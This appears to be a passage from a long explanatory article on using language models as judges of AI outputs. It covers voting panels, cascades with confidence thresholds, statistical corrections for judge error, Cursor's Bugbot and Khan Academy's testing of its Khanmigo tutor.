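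Repetition is also affordable because the provider charges only once for reading the prompt. Eight scores from GPT-5.4 mini cost 1.2 times as much as one from GPT-5.4 and were right 79.2% of the time. Eight from nano cost 0.4 times as much and were right 71.4% of the time. Lail and Markham conclude that repetition raises a weak model's floor "but not its ceiling".

Setting the temperature to zero would also make the verdicts consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that judges were less accurate without random sampling, and that the consensus of three sampled runs was more accurate than a single sampled run was on average.

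Having each judge vote more times does not remove the differences between judges. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), fixed differences in how severely judges score made up more than 94% of the variance in benchmark scores under the usual set-up. These differences matter most when a developer compares scores from different judges or checks scores against a fixed pass mark.

### Majority, unanimity, averages and weights

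The best way to combine verdicts depends on which mistakes do the most harm. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three cheap models judge 1,000 attempted proofs of Olympiad-style problems, each with a reference solution, and compared their verdicts with experts' grades. A majority vote passes a proof if at least two judges pass it, while a unanimity rule requires all three.

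| Rule | Passed, of 341 proofs the experts passed | Passed, of 659 proofs the experts failed | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 311 | 107 | 86.3% |
| Unanimity | 265 | 45 | 87.9% |

Requiring a unanimous vote let through fewer than half as many bad proofs but rejected 46 more good ones. The difference in overall agreement is within the margin of error. The shop might prefer to require a unanimous vote before sending replies automatically, because a false promise of a refund costs more than having an employee check an acceptable reply.

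On a sample of 200 proofs, the majority vote and Claude Opus 4.7 each agreed with the experts 85.5% of the time, but the vote cost $1.73 and Opus cost $32.45. One member of the panel, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the experts 87.5% of the time alone, for 32 cents. But on the full set, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the best member, and GPT-OSS-120B fell below the majority vote. Someone who has graded only a couple of hundred outputs may therefore pick the wrong judge, and a panel reduces that risk. Grayzel also found that the unanimous verdict varied less from run to run than the individual judges did.

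*AsymmetryZero* (2026) compared panels of five small models with panels of five leading models on individual grading criteria. It reports that the small models cost 97% less, but that the verdicts differed too often for one panel to replace the other.

Averaging suits scores better than yes-or-no verdicts, and it works best when the judges err in opposite directions. If three judges score a reply 8 points too high, 2 too low and 3 too low, their average is 1 point too high. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), the choice of model was the biggest source of disagreement between judges, and groups of three did better when they had to contain three different models than when a model could repeat.

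Averaging the judges' scores does not remove a bias they all share. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three leading models scored ten models' diagnoses for 300 patient records, a task that would have required more than 10,000 assessments by experts. The average of the three models' scores agreed fairly well with 300 scores from expert panels but was consistently stricter, so the researchers used the experts' scores to correct it.

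Weighted votes give better judges more influence. Suppose a panel has three independent judges, one right 90% of the time and two right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right only 79% of the time, because the weaker judges can outvote the best one. The ideal weight for an independent judge with accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.2 for the strong judge and 0.4 for each weak one. The strong judge's vote then always determines the result, so the panel is no more accurate than that judge alone.

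Weighting the votes can't fix mistakes that the whole panel makes. When Kohli weighted the nine judges by accuracy, the result on the first set rose only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across all four sets, no stable weighting method closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting. Estimating accurate weights also requires expert labels, which the shop could use to find the best single judge instead.

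### Discussion among judges

Judges can also read one another's arguments before deciding, so that a judge that noticed the invented strike could point it out to the others. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models marked answers as correct or incorrect. The best three-judge vote was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best judge alone. Discussion made the results worse. Across three set-ups, the best discussion in each scored 0.69 to 3.29 points below its strongest participant. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict gives the models little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can mislead a judge that was right.

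Discussion between models can also strengthen the biases a single judge already has. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired a judge with a critic and swapped the order of the two answers. Without a critic, one judge gave the same verdict in both orders on 77% of MT-Bench pairs. After one round with a critic, this fell to between 59% and 75%, depending on the critic, and later rounds recovered little. The researchers had encouraged the critic to disagree, so a less argumentative format might do less damage. The results were more resistant to bias when another model read the judges' independent verdicts and then decided.

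*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect little from discussion. It models each participant as updating its belief based on the others' answers, and proves that the participant's expected belief in the right answer then stays the same from round to round. Under those assumptions, the gain comes from voting, since discussion only shifts beliefs at random.

Yang and colleagues saw large improvements when a weak judge debated a strong one. Qwen3-4B gained 24 points after debating GLM-5.1 and reached 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the pair cost more and did no better. Part of the gain may also not have come from the debate, because the program recorded unreadable first verdicts as votes for answer A. It did not log how often this happened.

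### Bugbot's eight passes

The company Cursor used voting in Bugbot, a product that reports possible bugs in proposed code changes before they are merged. According to Kaplan's *Building a better Bugbot*, the version launched in July 2025 reviewed each change eight times in parallel. Each pass received the edited parts of the code in a different order, to steer the model towards different lines of reasoning. Bugbot then grouped similar findings, dropped any bug that only one pass had found, and had another model check the rest for false alarms.

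Suppose each pass has a 40% chance of noticing a real bug and a 5% chance of raising a particular false alarm, and the passes are independent. Reporting everything would catch the bug 98% of the time but raise the false alarm 34% of the time. Requiring at least two passes to agree would lower these figures to 89% and 6%. But a false alarm that the model raises on 60% of passes would still pass the vote 99% of the time. The separate check is still necessary because voting can't remove a persistent misunderstanding of the code.

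Cursor adopted the vote because its engineers thought the results were better. It later created a live measure, the resolution rate, which is the share of reported bugs that the programmer fixes before the change is merged. A model classifies each bug as fixed or not, and when Cursor checked these classifications with the programmers, nearly all were correct. The company then tested dozens of changes to Bugbot. Many that had seemed promising lowered its metrics, and Kaplan writes that many of the engineers' early judgements were correct.

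By January 2026 the resolution rate had risen from 52% to over 70%. These figures don't show how much the vote helped, since it was already in use at the start. The largest gains came in autumn 2025, when Cursor replaced the fixed passes with an agent that decides which parts of the code to investigate.

In a later comparison of public projects, Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* gives Bugbot a resolution rate of 78%, against 63% for its closest rival. Zhao treats unresolved reports as false alarms, but a programmer may also leave a real bug for later. The rate also ignores bugs that the reviewer missed, so a company could raise it, like acceptance rate, by reporting fewer bugs. Bugbot's average number of reported bugs per review rose from 0.4 to 0.7 as its rate improved up to January, so the improvement did not come from reporting less.

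## Cheap models first, expensive models or people when needed

With a panel, developers pay for every judge to read every output. They can often save more by using an expensive model for only part of the work. In draft-and-check, a cheap model writes the answers, and an expensive model grades them and rewrites the ones it rejects. In a cascade, a cheap model does the grading and passes low-confidence cases to a more expensive model or a person. The savings from draft-and-check are limited because grading an answer isn't much cheaper than writing one. A cascade can save a lot, but only if the cheap model's confidence tends to be low when its grades are wrong.

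### What grading costs compared with writing

Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. Suppose the expensive model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A complaint and the shop's instructions together take up 1,000 tokens, and a reply takes up 500. The model has to read all 1,500 tokens to grade the reply.

| Task | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
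|---|---|---|---|
| Write the reply | 1,000 | 500 | $0.0105 |
| Grade it in 20 tokens | 1,500 | 20 | $0.0048 |
| Reason for 500 tokens, then grade it | 1,500 | 520 | $0.0123 |

A short grade costs almost half as much as writing the reply, and a grade with reasoning costs more than the reply. If a cheap model drafts each reply for $0.001, and the expensive model rejects and rewrites a share r of the drafts, then

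cost per reply = $0.001 + $0.0048 + r × $0.0105

This is less than $0.0105 only if r is below about 45%. A 1,000-token rubric would add $0.003 to each grade and lower the limit to 16%, unless the provider discounts text it has read before. If the grader reasons before grading, the shop loses money even when it accepts every draft.

Suppose 70% of the cheap model's drafts are acceptable, and the grader rejects 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. It rejects 34% of all drafts, and the average reply costs $0.0094, a saving of 11%. Out of 1,000 replies, 30 bad drafts get through. If 5% of the expensive model's replies are bad, its rewrites add 17 more, for a total of 47. There would be 50 if the expensive model had written every reply. The true total is probably higher than 47, since the rejected drafts tend to be for the harder complaints.

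Grading can cost more than the work being graded. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which tests models on specific applications, 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as converting the files that the judges graded.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A cascade needs a rule for when to accept the cheap judge's verdict. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) derives one that guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people, for judges that pick the better of two answers.

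The method starts by estimating the judge's confidence. The probability that a model assigns to its own verdict is a poor estimate. On one set of chatbot answers, it typically differed from the actual rate of agreement with people by 22 percentage points for GPT-4-turbo and 37 for the small model Mistral-7B. Jung and colleagues instead show the judge five examples of one annotator's choices and ask it to predict that person's choice on a new pair. They repeat this for five annotators and average the probabilities, so confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. The typical error fell to under 10 points for GPT-4-turbo and under 8 for Mistral-7B. GPT-4-turbo's error still fell to 11 points when the researchers gave the examples random labels, so most of the improvement doesn't come from imitating real people.

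The next step is to choose a confidence threshold, using about 500 pairs that people have already labelled. Jung and colleagues begin with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the labelled pairs that reach it. A low count may be luck, so they calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. If the judge disagrees with people on k of n pairs, then

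upper bound = the largest rate R at which the chance of k or fewer disagreements in n pairs is at least δ

where δ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low. They keep lowering the threshold as long as the bound stays at or below α, the highest disagreement rate the user will tolerate.

Suppose the shop tolerates 15% disagreement and sets δ at 10%. At some threshold, 200 labelled pairs qualify. If the judge disagrees with people on 22 of them (11%), the bound is about 14.4% and the threshold passes. With 24 disagreements (12%), the bound is about 15.5%, so the shop has to keep the previous, stricter threshold.

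For a cascade, the researchers repeat the procedure for each judge, from the cheapest to the most expensive, using only the labelled pairs that the earlier judges were unsure about. They divide δ equally among the judges. If the last judge is also unsure, the cascade gives no verdict. The guarantee is that

P(the verdict agrees with people, given that the cascade reaches one) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the labelled pairs. If many shops each labelled 500 pairs of their own, at least nine in ten would get a cascade that agrees with people on 85% or more of the pairs it decides. The guarantee doesn't cover the undecided pairs.

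Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo, in that order, on Chatbot Arena data, with a target of 85% agreement with people. The cascade met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4-turbo met it in only 54% of splits when they set its threshold by the observed disagreement rate instead of the upper bound on that rate. Without a threshold, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on about 78% of pairs and never met the target.

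| Who decided | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 11% |
| Nobody | 37% |

The two cheap judges decided about half of the pairs. With a target of 80%, the cascade decided 79% of pairs, and the cheap judges made 88% of those decisions.

These savings shrink when each judge has to simulate five annotators, because that takes five calls. The five-annotator cascade decided 63.2% of pairs and cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every pair. With one simulated annotator, the cascade decided 60.9% and cost 0.66 times as much as that GPT-4-turbo baseline. The five-annotator version may still be worth the money if people handle the undecided pairs. If one GPT-4-turbo call costs half a cent, the extra calls add about $11 per 1,000 pairs and leave 23 fewer for the complaints manager. At two minutes each, that saves her about 46 minutes.

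### When inputs change

The proof applies only if the new pairs come from the same source as the labelled ones. To see what happens when they don't, Jung and colleagues set the thresholds on answers from some models and tested them on answers from others. The cascade still met its 85% target in 91% of splits, but it decided 55% of pairs instead of 63%.

That is reassuring for a shop that switches to a new model, but both sets of answers came from the same website's users, so the test gives little evidence about other changes. If the shop starts selling subscriptions, or its assistant starts writing in a style that misleads the judge, the judge's confidence may stay high while its agreement with people drops. The shop would then have to label new examples and set the thresholds again.

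Undecided cases can also bias a comparison between models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) raises this objection to the approach. Suppose a cascade decides 60% of complaints, and both the old and the new assistant handle 90% of those acceptably. On the other 40%, the old assistant's replies are acceptable 80% of the time and the new one's 60%. The two assistants score equally on the complaints the cascade decides, but the old one is better by 8 percentage points overall. Whoever compares them has to send at least a sample of the undecided complaints to a person.

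### Cascades with stronger models

In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), Li, Miao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a cascade that combined GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a commercial model that returns only a verdict and probabilities. Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgements, while GPT-6 Astra cost $12.18, about 277 times as much. The cascade accepted Jev's verdict if its confidence, averaged over both orderings of the answers, reached a threshold set in advance.

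| Test pairs | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 Astra alone | Escalated | Cost compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Two new sets of hard pairs (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

On the RewardBench and JudgeBench pairs combined, the cascade escalated 31% of pairs but cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 Astra alone. The escalated pairs were therefore about 1.3 times as expensive to judge as the average pair, so a developer who budgets by the number of escalations will underestimate the cost.

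The cascade also saves less money when the first judge is weaker. When the researchers put GPT-4.1 mini first on the JudgeBench pairs, its confidence was high enough to settle only 8% of them, and the cascade cut the cost by less than 2%. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, a first judge that does little better than guessing escalates 90% to 100% of items.

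Choosing a different expensive judge can save as much as building a cascade. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 91.1% of 4,850 public test items and GPT-6 Astra on 90.0%, although GPT-5.6 Sol costs half as much.

A threshold that suits one task may be wrong for another, so Li and colleagues also tested how many labelled examples a developer needs to choose one. In simulations, they chose the cheapest threshold that appeared to lose no more than 2 points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 Astra. However many labels they used, the cascade lost more than 2 points on other pairs in 40% to 50% of the simulations. When they required a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within 2 points, the cascade exceeded that limit in about 5% of simulations with roughly 100 labels. Setting separate thresholds for the two benchmarks reduced this to under 1%.

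Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in two situations. Among pairs where Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 7.9% when the wrong answer was more elaborate and on 1.5% when the right answer was. The judges did even worse at spotting invented facts in long answers without a reference text. Jev was right 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 0.91, and GPT-5.4 was right 56% of the time with an average of 0.96. Escalating to a stronger judge therefore won't help the shop if neither judge has access to the order records.

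Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, are more sceptical. They compared Jev with three inexpensive language models on nine sets of outputs that people had graded against written criteria. The best cascade was only 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when they chose its threshold using the same data they tested it on. To see why, they examined Jev's most confident mistakes on the seven sets graded on a scale. The other models repeated 96% of them, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated 95%.

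Both studies support using a cascade to save money. In Rao and Callison-Burch's main test, a cascade that matched the best language model cost less than half as much on seven of the nine sets. The studies disagree about accuracy, probably because their tasks differ. JudgeBench pairs have a correct answer that a reasoning model can work out, and GPT-6 Astra corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors there. Essay and conversation ratings may depend on conventions that the human graders knew but that a stronger model can't work out because the written criteria omit them. A developer can check which situation applies by running both judges on labelled examples and counting how many of the cheap judge's mistakes the expensive one corrects.

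### Why a weaker judge can at best halve the labels

A developer who wants an overall pass rate doesn't need a correct verdict on every item. People can label a small sample, which the developer uses to correct the average of many model grades. Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels this can save. Their answer depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones. Even with unlimited free model grades,

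human labels needed = (1 − ρ²) × labels needed without the judge

If a judge's agreement with the true grades is no higher than the evaluated model's own pass rate, ρ² provably can't exceed one half, so the judge saves at most half of the labels.

Suppose 90% of an assistant's replies are good, and a judge grades 90% of the replies correctly. Out of 1,000 replies, 100 are bad and the judge makes 100 mistakes. How much the judge helps depends on how many of those mistakes are bad replies it accepts and how many are good replies it rejects.

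| The judge's 100 mistakes | ρ² | Labels needed instead of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| It passes all 100 bad replies | 0 | 500 |
| It passes 50 bad replies and fails 50 good ones | 0.20 | 401 |
| It fails 100 good replies | 0.44 | 278 |

All three judges have 90% agreement, but the first is useless because it passes everything. The third catches every bad reply, but it also flags one good reply for each bad one. As the assistant improves and bad replies become rarer, a judge has to make fewer mistakes to stay equally useful.

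The proof assumes that grades are pass or fail, that people label a random sample, and that the correction gives the right answer on average. It also assumes that the developer knows nothing about the judge's errors except what can be learned from the labels. Dorner and colleagues extend the result to judges that give probabilities, but only for one standard correction method.

The most debatable condition compares the judge's agreement with the model's pass rate, which makes sense only if judging is about as hard as doing the task. Checking a refund against an order record is easier than writing a tactful reply, so an older model may judge refunds very accurately. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit on the saving rises from a factor of two to four. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench with pass-or-fail grades, however, the saving exceeded a factor of two only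 when leading models judged the much weaker LLaMA2-7B, and it was often much smaller. When Llama 3.1 405B graded MMLU answers with probabilities instead, the saving also slightly exceeded a factor of two for Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

The formula also gives a rough estimate for GDPval's automated grader, which agreed with an expert about 66% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that a model wins half of its comparisons and the grader errs equally in both directions, ρ is 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32 and ρ² is about 0.10. The grader would then reduce the number of expert labels needed by about a tenth.

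Without human labels, a judge weaker than the models it scores can reverse their ranking. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a tester uses its answers as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 plus 10 more. B is more accurate, but it scores 90 and A scores 95, because a model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Real models don't overlap this exactly, but when Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, judged the ten best models on MMLU, its ranking differed strongly from the true one. For the newest models, testers therefore need roughly as many expert labels as before, or tasks on which checking is much easier than answering.

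Some researchers try to make checking easier. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), weaker models judge debates between stronger ones, so an opponent can point out flaws that the judge would have missed. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained models to write solutions that a small model could check. If such methods make the judge more accurate than the model it grades, the factor-of-two limit no longer applies.

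### Which items experts should see

The limit also assumes that the items people label are chosen at random, so a developer may do better by choosing them deliberately, for example by showing experts the items the judge is least sure about. A judge may be unsure because it lacks knowledge or because people disagree, and an extra label helps much more in the first case. In *Trust or Escalate*, people agreed with the majority 90% of the time on pairs the cascade decided, but 82% of the time on pairs it left undecided.

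*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) estimates the two kinds of uncertainty separately. A model predicted the distribution of labels for 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Lail then simulated buying extra labels for a tenth of the pairs. Choosing the pairs with the highest estimated epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more information can reduce, removed 83% more error than choosing those with the highest total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels did about as well, so that simpler method is worth trying first.

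Asking the judge how confident it is may not help. In another of Lail's tests, the judge predicted the rolls of loaded dice. Its average reported confidence was 91 out of 100 with no information about a die and 0.4 with a weak hint, although its predictions were equally bad in both cases. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra's stated confidence did track its errors well, so a developer has to check whether stated confidence is reliable for each judge and task.

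Sending experts only the uncertain items also means that nobody sees the judge's confident mistakes. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving every item some chance of a human audit. The chance is higher where the human verdict is harder to predict, and each audited item has a weight of 1 divided by its chance of being audited.

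Suppose a judge's confidence is low for 200 of the shop's 1,000 replies and high for the other 800. The manager audits half of the low-confidence replies and a twentieth of the high-confidence ones.

| Judge's confidence | Replies | Audited | Bad replies found | Weight | Estimated bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 200 | 100 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Confident | 800 | 40 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 32 | | 100 |

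Without the weights, she would estimate that 23% of replies are bad (32 of 140) instead of 10%. The two bad replies found in audits of confident verdicts account for 40% of the estimated total of bad replies. This part of the estimate is very uncertain, since finding one more bad reply in those audits would add 20 to the total, so the audit rate for confident verdicts shouldn't be too low.

On Chatbot Arena data, Gao and colleagues' method needed about 870 human labels to estimate an average to within about 5 points either way, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. Its margin of error also stays valid if the auditor checks the estimate after every label and stops once it is precise enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval.

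*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) finds that how much a developer gains by choosing which items the expensive rater grades depends on how large the cheap rater's errors are overall, how much the expensive rater's grades vary, and whether the cheap rater's errors are much larger on some items than on others. If the cheap rater is equally unreliable on every item, the developer might as well choose items at random.

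## Khanmigo: from expert labels to a model judge to live experiments

Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons and practice problems, has judged its AI tutor Khanmigo in all three ways. Education experts labelled conversations, a model judge now applies the same labels to many more, and A/B tests compare new versions of the tutor by what students do next. Two economists have also run a trial in schools to see whether students with access to the tutor learned more maths.

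Khanmigo launched in March 2023. It appears beside a practice problem and is supposed to offer hints and questions without revealing the answer. In GrowthBook's *What I Learned from Khan Academy About A/B Testing AI*, Kelli Hill, Khan Academy's head of data, calls the earliest testing "vibes-based prompt engineering". Staff tried prompts in Slack threads and judged the replies by feel. GrowthBook makes the A/B testing software that Khan Academy uses, so it has an interest in the story. Kristen DiCerbo of Khan Academy told Education Week (2025) that the model answered the same prompt differently every time, so the team had to run each prompt repeatedly. An internal tool made that easier, but people still had to read the replies, which could be polished and still be poor tutoring.

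### A scale of mental effort

The team looked at the students' side of the conversation. *Cognitive Engagement in GenAI Tutor Conversations* (Weatherholtz, Hill and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework from education research that ranks learning activities by how much thinking they require. It keeps three of the framework's levels and drops the fourth, "interactive", because that level applies to two learners who build an idea together. The examples below are invented and are about the area of a triangle.

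| Level | What the student does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Asks for the answer, guesses, or replies "yes" or "idk" | "just tell me" |
| Active | Follows the tutor's steps without adding anything | "6 × 8 is 48" |
| Constructive | Explains, draws a conclusion or asks a specific question | "Is it half because two of these make a rectangle?" |

Cognitive engagement here means mental effort, which can move in the opposite direction from engagement metrics like session length or clicks. A student who types "idk" a dozen times has a long conversation but is passive throughout.

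Two experts labelled 107 conversations by the student's dominant behaviour. They discussed their disagreements and refined the rubric until they agreed well. The team then turned the rubric into a prompt for GPT-4o and revised it until the model's labels matched the experts'. As in HealthBench, a model now applies the experts' criteria. The figures in brackets are Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa.

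| Level | Two experts | One expert and the judge (344 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 93% (0.76) | 90% (0.80) |
| Active | 85% (0.67) | 87% (0.69) |
| Constructive | 88% (0.75) | 94% (0.80) |

The judge agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert did. The figures may slightly overstate agreement, because the team kept revising the rubric and the prompt until agreement was high enough.

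Weatherholtz and colleagues then had the judge label about 200,000 conversations from six US school districts. It classed 72% as passive, 22% as active and 0.7% as constructive, with the rest off topic. To see whether effort was linked to learning, they compared conversations by the same student and allowed for the difficulty of the skill. Students were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to solve the next problem after an active conversation than after a passive one, and about 10 points more likely after a constructive one. But the study didn't assign students to different levels of effort, and a student who is more motivated one day may both explain her reasoning and get the next problem right. Students also used the tutor on that next problem in about 60% of cases.

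Students' behaviour is still worth measuring alongside the tutor's replies. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI tutors in a university programming course. The tutors differed by less than 6 points on eight measures of teaching quality, but the share of feedback that students acted on was 9 to 21 points higher for the second tutor, depending on the assignment. The tutors ran in different years, so differences between the students may explain part of that gap.

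### Testing new versions on live conversations

*Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Khan Academy tests changes to Khanmigo. Developers first try a change on stored examples, such as 63 conversations in which the tutor had given away the answer. They used to optimise the tutor on such sets, but scores soon passed 80%, and the sets were too small to detect further gains. Developers now use the sets only to catch obvious faults, then run a live experiment for one or two weeks.

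In most experiments, Khan Academy randomly assigns each conversation to a version of the tutor, so the same student may get the old version on one problem and the new one on the next. This gives many more units to compare than assigning each student to a version would. For large interface changes, Khan Academy assigns students instead, so that nobody has to switch back and forth.

Assigning versions by conversation has a drawback, because a student's experience in one conversation can affect the next. If the new version annoys her so much that she stops using the tutor, the conversations she would have had are missing from both versions' results. The experiment can show which version works better within a conversation, but it is poorly suited to showing which one students will keep using.

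On practice problems, the main measure is next-item correctness, the share of students who solve the next problem in the same exercise after a conversation with the tutor. It counts only students who attempt that problem without the tutor. This makes it a much better sign of learning than a thumbs-up, but a new version of the tutor can also change the score by changing which students are counted. Suppose 600 strong students each have an 80% chance of solving the next problem alone, and 400 weaker students each have a 40% chance. If all of them try it alone, the expected score is 64%. If a new version leads half of the weaker students to ask for help again, the expected score rises to 70%, although nobody has learned more.

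Khan Academy also tracks the tutor's speed, its maths errors and how often it gives away the answer. In its public account of its tests from October 2025 to April 2026, Khan Academy calls maths errors and given-away answers guardrail metrics. Udeshi and colleagues class them as secondary metrics, which are allowed to get slightly worse if a primary metric improves. They reserve "guardrail" for server errors and the number of conversations, where a bad result means that the experiment itself has gone wrong.

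These are some of the results, with 95% margins of error. The percentages are evidently changes relative to the old version, because a tutor that gave away the answer in 97% of conversations would be unusable.

| Change | Next-item correctness | Cognitive engagement | Answers given away | Messages per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model (GPT-4.1) for the tutor | – | – | −96.7% ± 4.7 | +9.9% ± 2.1 |
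| Newer model for checking maths | +3.4% ± 3.4 | +19.3% ± 12.1 | – | −3.5% ± 1.8 |
| Tutor sees the student's level in the skill | – | – | −55.2% ± 7.4 | +2.8% ± 1.7 |
| Tutor reviews earlier skills first | +2.7% ± 2.5 | – | – | – |
| Tutor sees the student's recent attempts | +3.4% ± 3.8 | – | – | +2.5% ± 2.7 |
| Less guidance from the maths checker | – | −18.1% ± 7.5 | −85.5% ± 5.6 | +7.7% ± 2.3 |

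A dash means the paper lists no significant change. In both experiments where cognitive engagement changed, the number of messages changed in the opposite direction. A team that had optimised for longer conversations would have rejected the newer maths checker, which seems to have made students think more.

The gain from showing the tutor recent attempts was 3.4% with a margin of 3.8, so the true gain could be zero. Khan Academy counts it as a success because its rule is looser than a 95% margin. The team launches a change if the testing software estimates its "chance to win" at more than 95% and no guardrail suffers. A standard calculation gives this change about a 96% chance of being a real improvement, while Khan Academy gives 97.5%. The rule also lets through about one in twenty changes that do nothing, and the team ran more than 40 experiments in five months, so a couple of its successes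 may be luck. Udeshi and colleagues put the combined improvement at 10% for next-item correctness and 14% for cognitive engagement.

### Fewer answers given away, but less effort

The last change in the table was to a separate program that checks the student's maths before the tutor replies and passes notes to the tutor. The notes included a guidance section that was sometimes long. The developers told the program to concentrate on the student's own steps and on getting the maths right. This had two effects that seem to conflict: the tutor gave away 85.5% fewer final answers, and cognitive engagement fell by 18%.

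Udeshi and colleagues believe that the old guidance had weakened the effect of the tutor's main instructions, including the one to withhold answers. They attribute the fall in engagement to students who kept asking for the answer once the tutor stopped giving it. The judge may label a conversation active if a student gets the answer and then works through the steps to see why it is right, but it will label the conversation passive if the tutor refuses and she types "just tell me" five more times. Such repeated requests would also explain why conversations got longer. If about 22% of conversations were at least active beforehand, as in the six districts, an 18% fall means about four in every hundred changed category.

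The explanation is plausible, but the guidance may also have helped the tutor ask good questions, in which case students now have less to think about. Khan Academy could check this by splitting the conversations by the student's first message, which comes before either version replies. If engagement also fell among students who didn't open by asking for the answer, answer-seeking can't be the whole explanation. Next-item correctness did not change significantly, so the experiment provides little evidence that students learned more or less.

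The reduction will probably also shrink over time. Students soon find new ways to get an answer out of Khanmigo, and Udeshi and colleagues report that each improvement on this measure loses some of its effect after launch. A two-week test ends before most students have adapted.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

Khan Academy's judge for maths errors has a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.05, so it flags 5% of conversations that contain no error. Its false negative rate (FNR) is 0.41, so it misses 41% of conversations that contain an error. Suppose it flags 8% of 10,000 conversations.

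| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths error | 328 | 228 | 556 |
| No maths error | 472 | 8,972 | 9,444 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

More than half of the flags are false alarms, because conversations without errors are so much more common. If θ is the true error rate, then

observed rate = θ × (1 − FNR) + (1 − θ) × FPR

and solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR) = (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.54 ≈ 5.6%

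The two error rates are themselves estimates from conversations that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how that uncertainty carries over. If the judge labels n conversations, and people have labelled m₀ without errors and m₁ with errors, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[observed × (1 − observed)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² × FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁] / (1 − FPR − FNR)²

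Suppose the judge labels 100,000 conversations. If its error rates were known exactly, the standard error would be 0.16 percentage points. If those rates are estimated from experts' labels on 400 conversations without errors and 100 with errors, the standard error is 2.0 points, and the true rate could plausibly be between 1.7% and 9.4%. Judging a million conversations would hardly help. About 93% of the variance comes from the false positive rate, so the experts should label more conversations without errors. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

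Udeshi and colleagues apply this kind of correction to every model-judge result, which may explain why Khan Academy's public account gives a reduction of only 50% in given-away answers for what appears to be the same change to the maths checker. The judge for given-away answers has an FPR of 0.03. Suppose it flagged 7.2% of the old version's conversations and 3.6% of the new version's, a fall of half. Subtracting 3 percentage points for false positives leaves 4.2% and 0.6%, a fall of 86%. (The division by 1 − FPR − FNR cancels out.) If the FPR were 0.02, the fall would be 69%. A margin of error that ignored uncertainty in the FPR would therefore be much too narrow.

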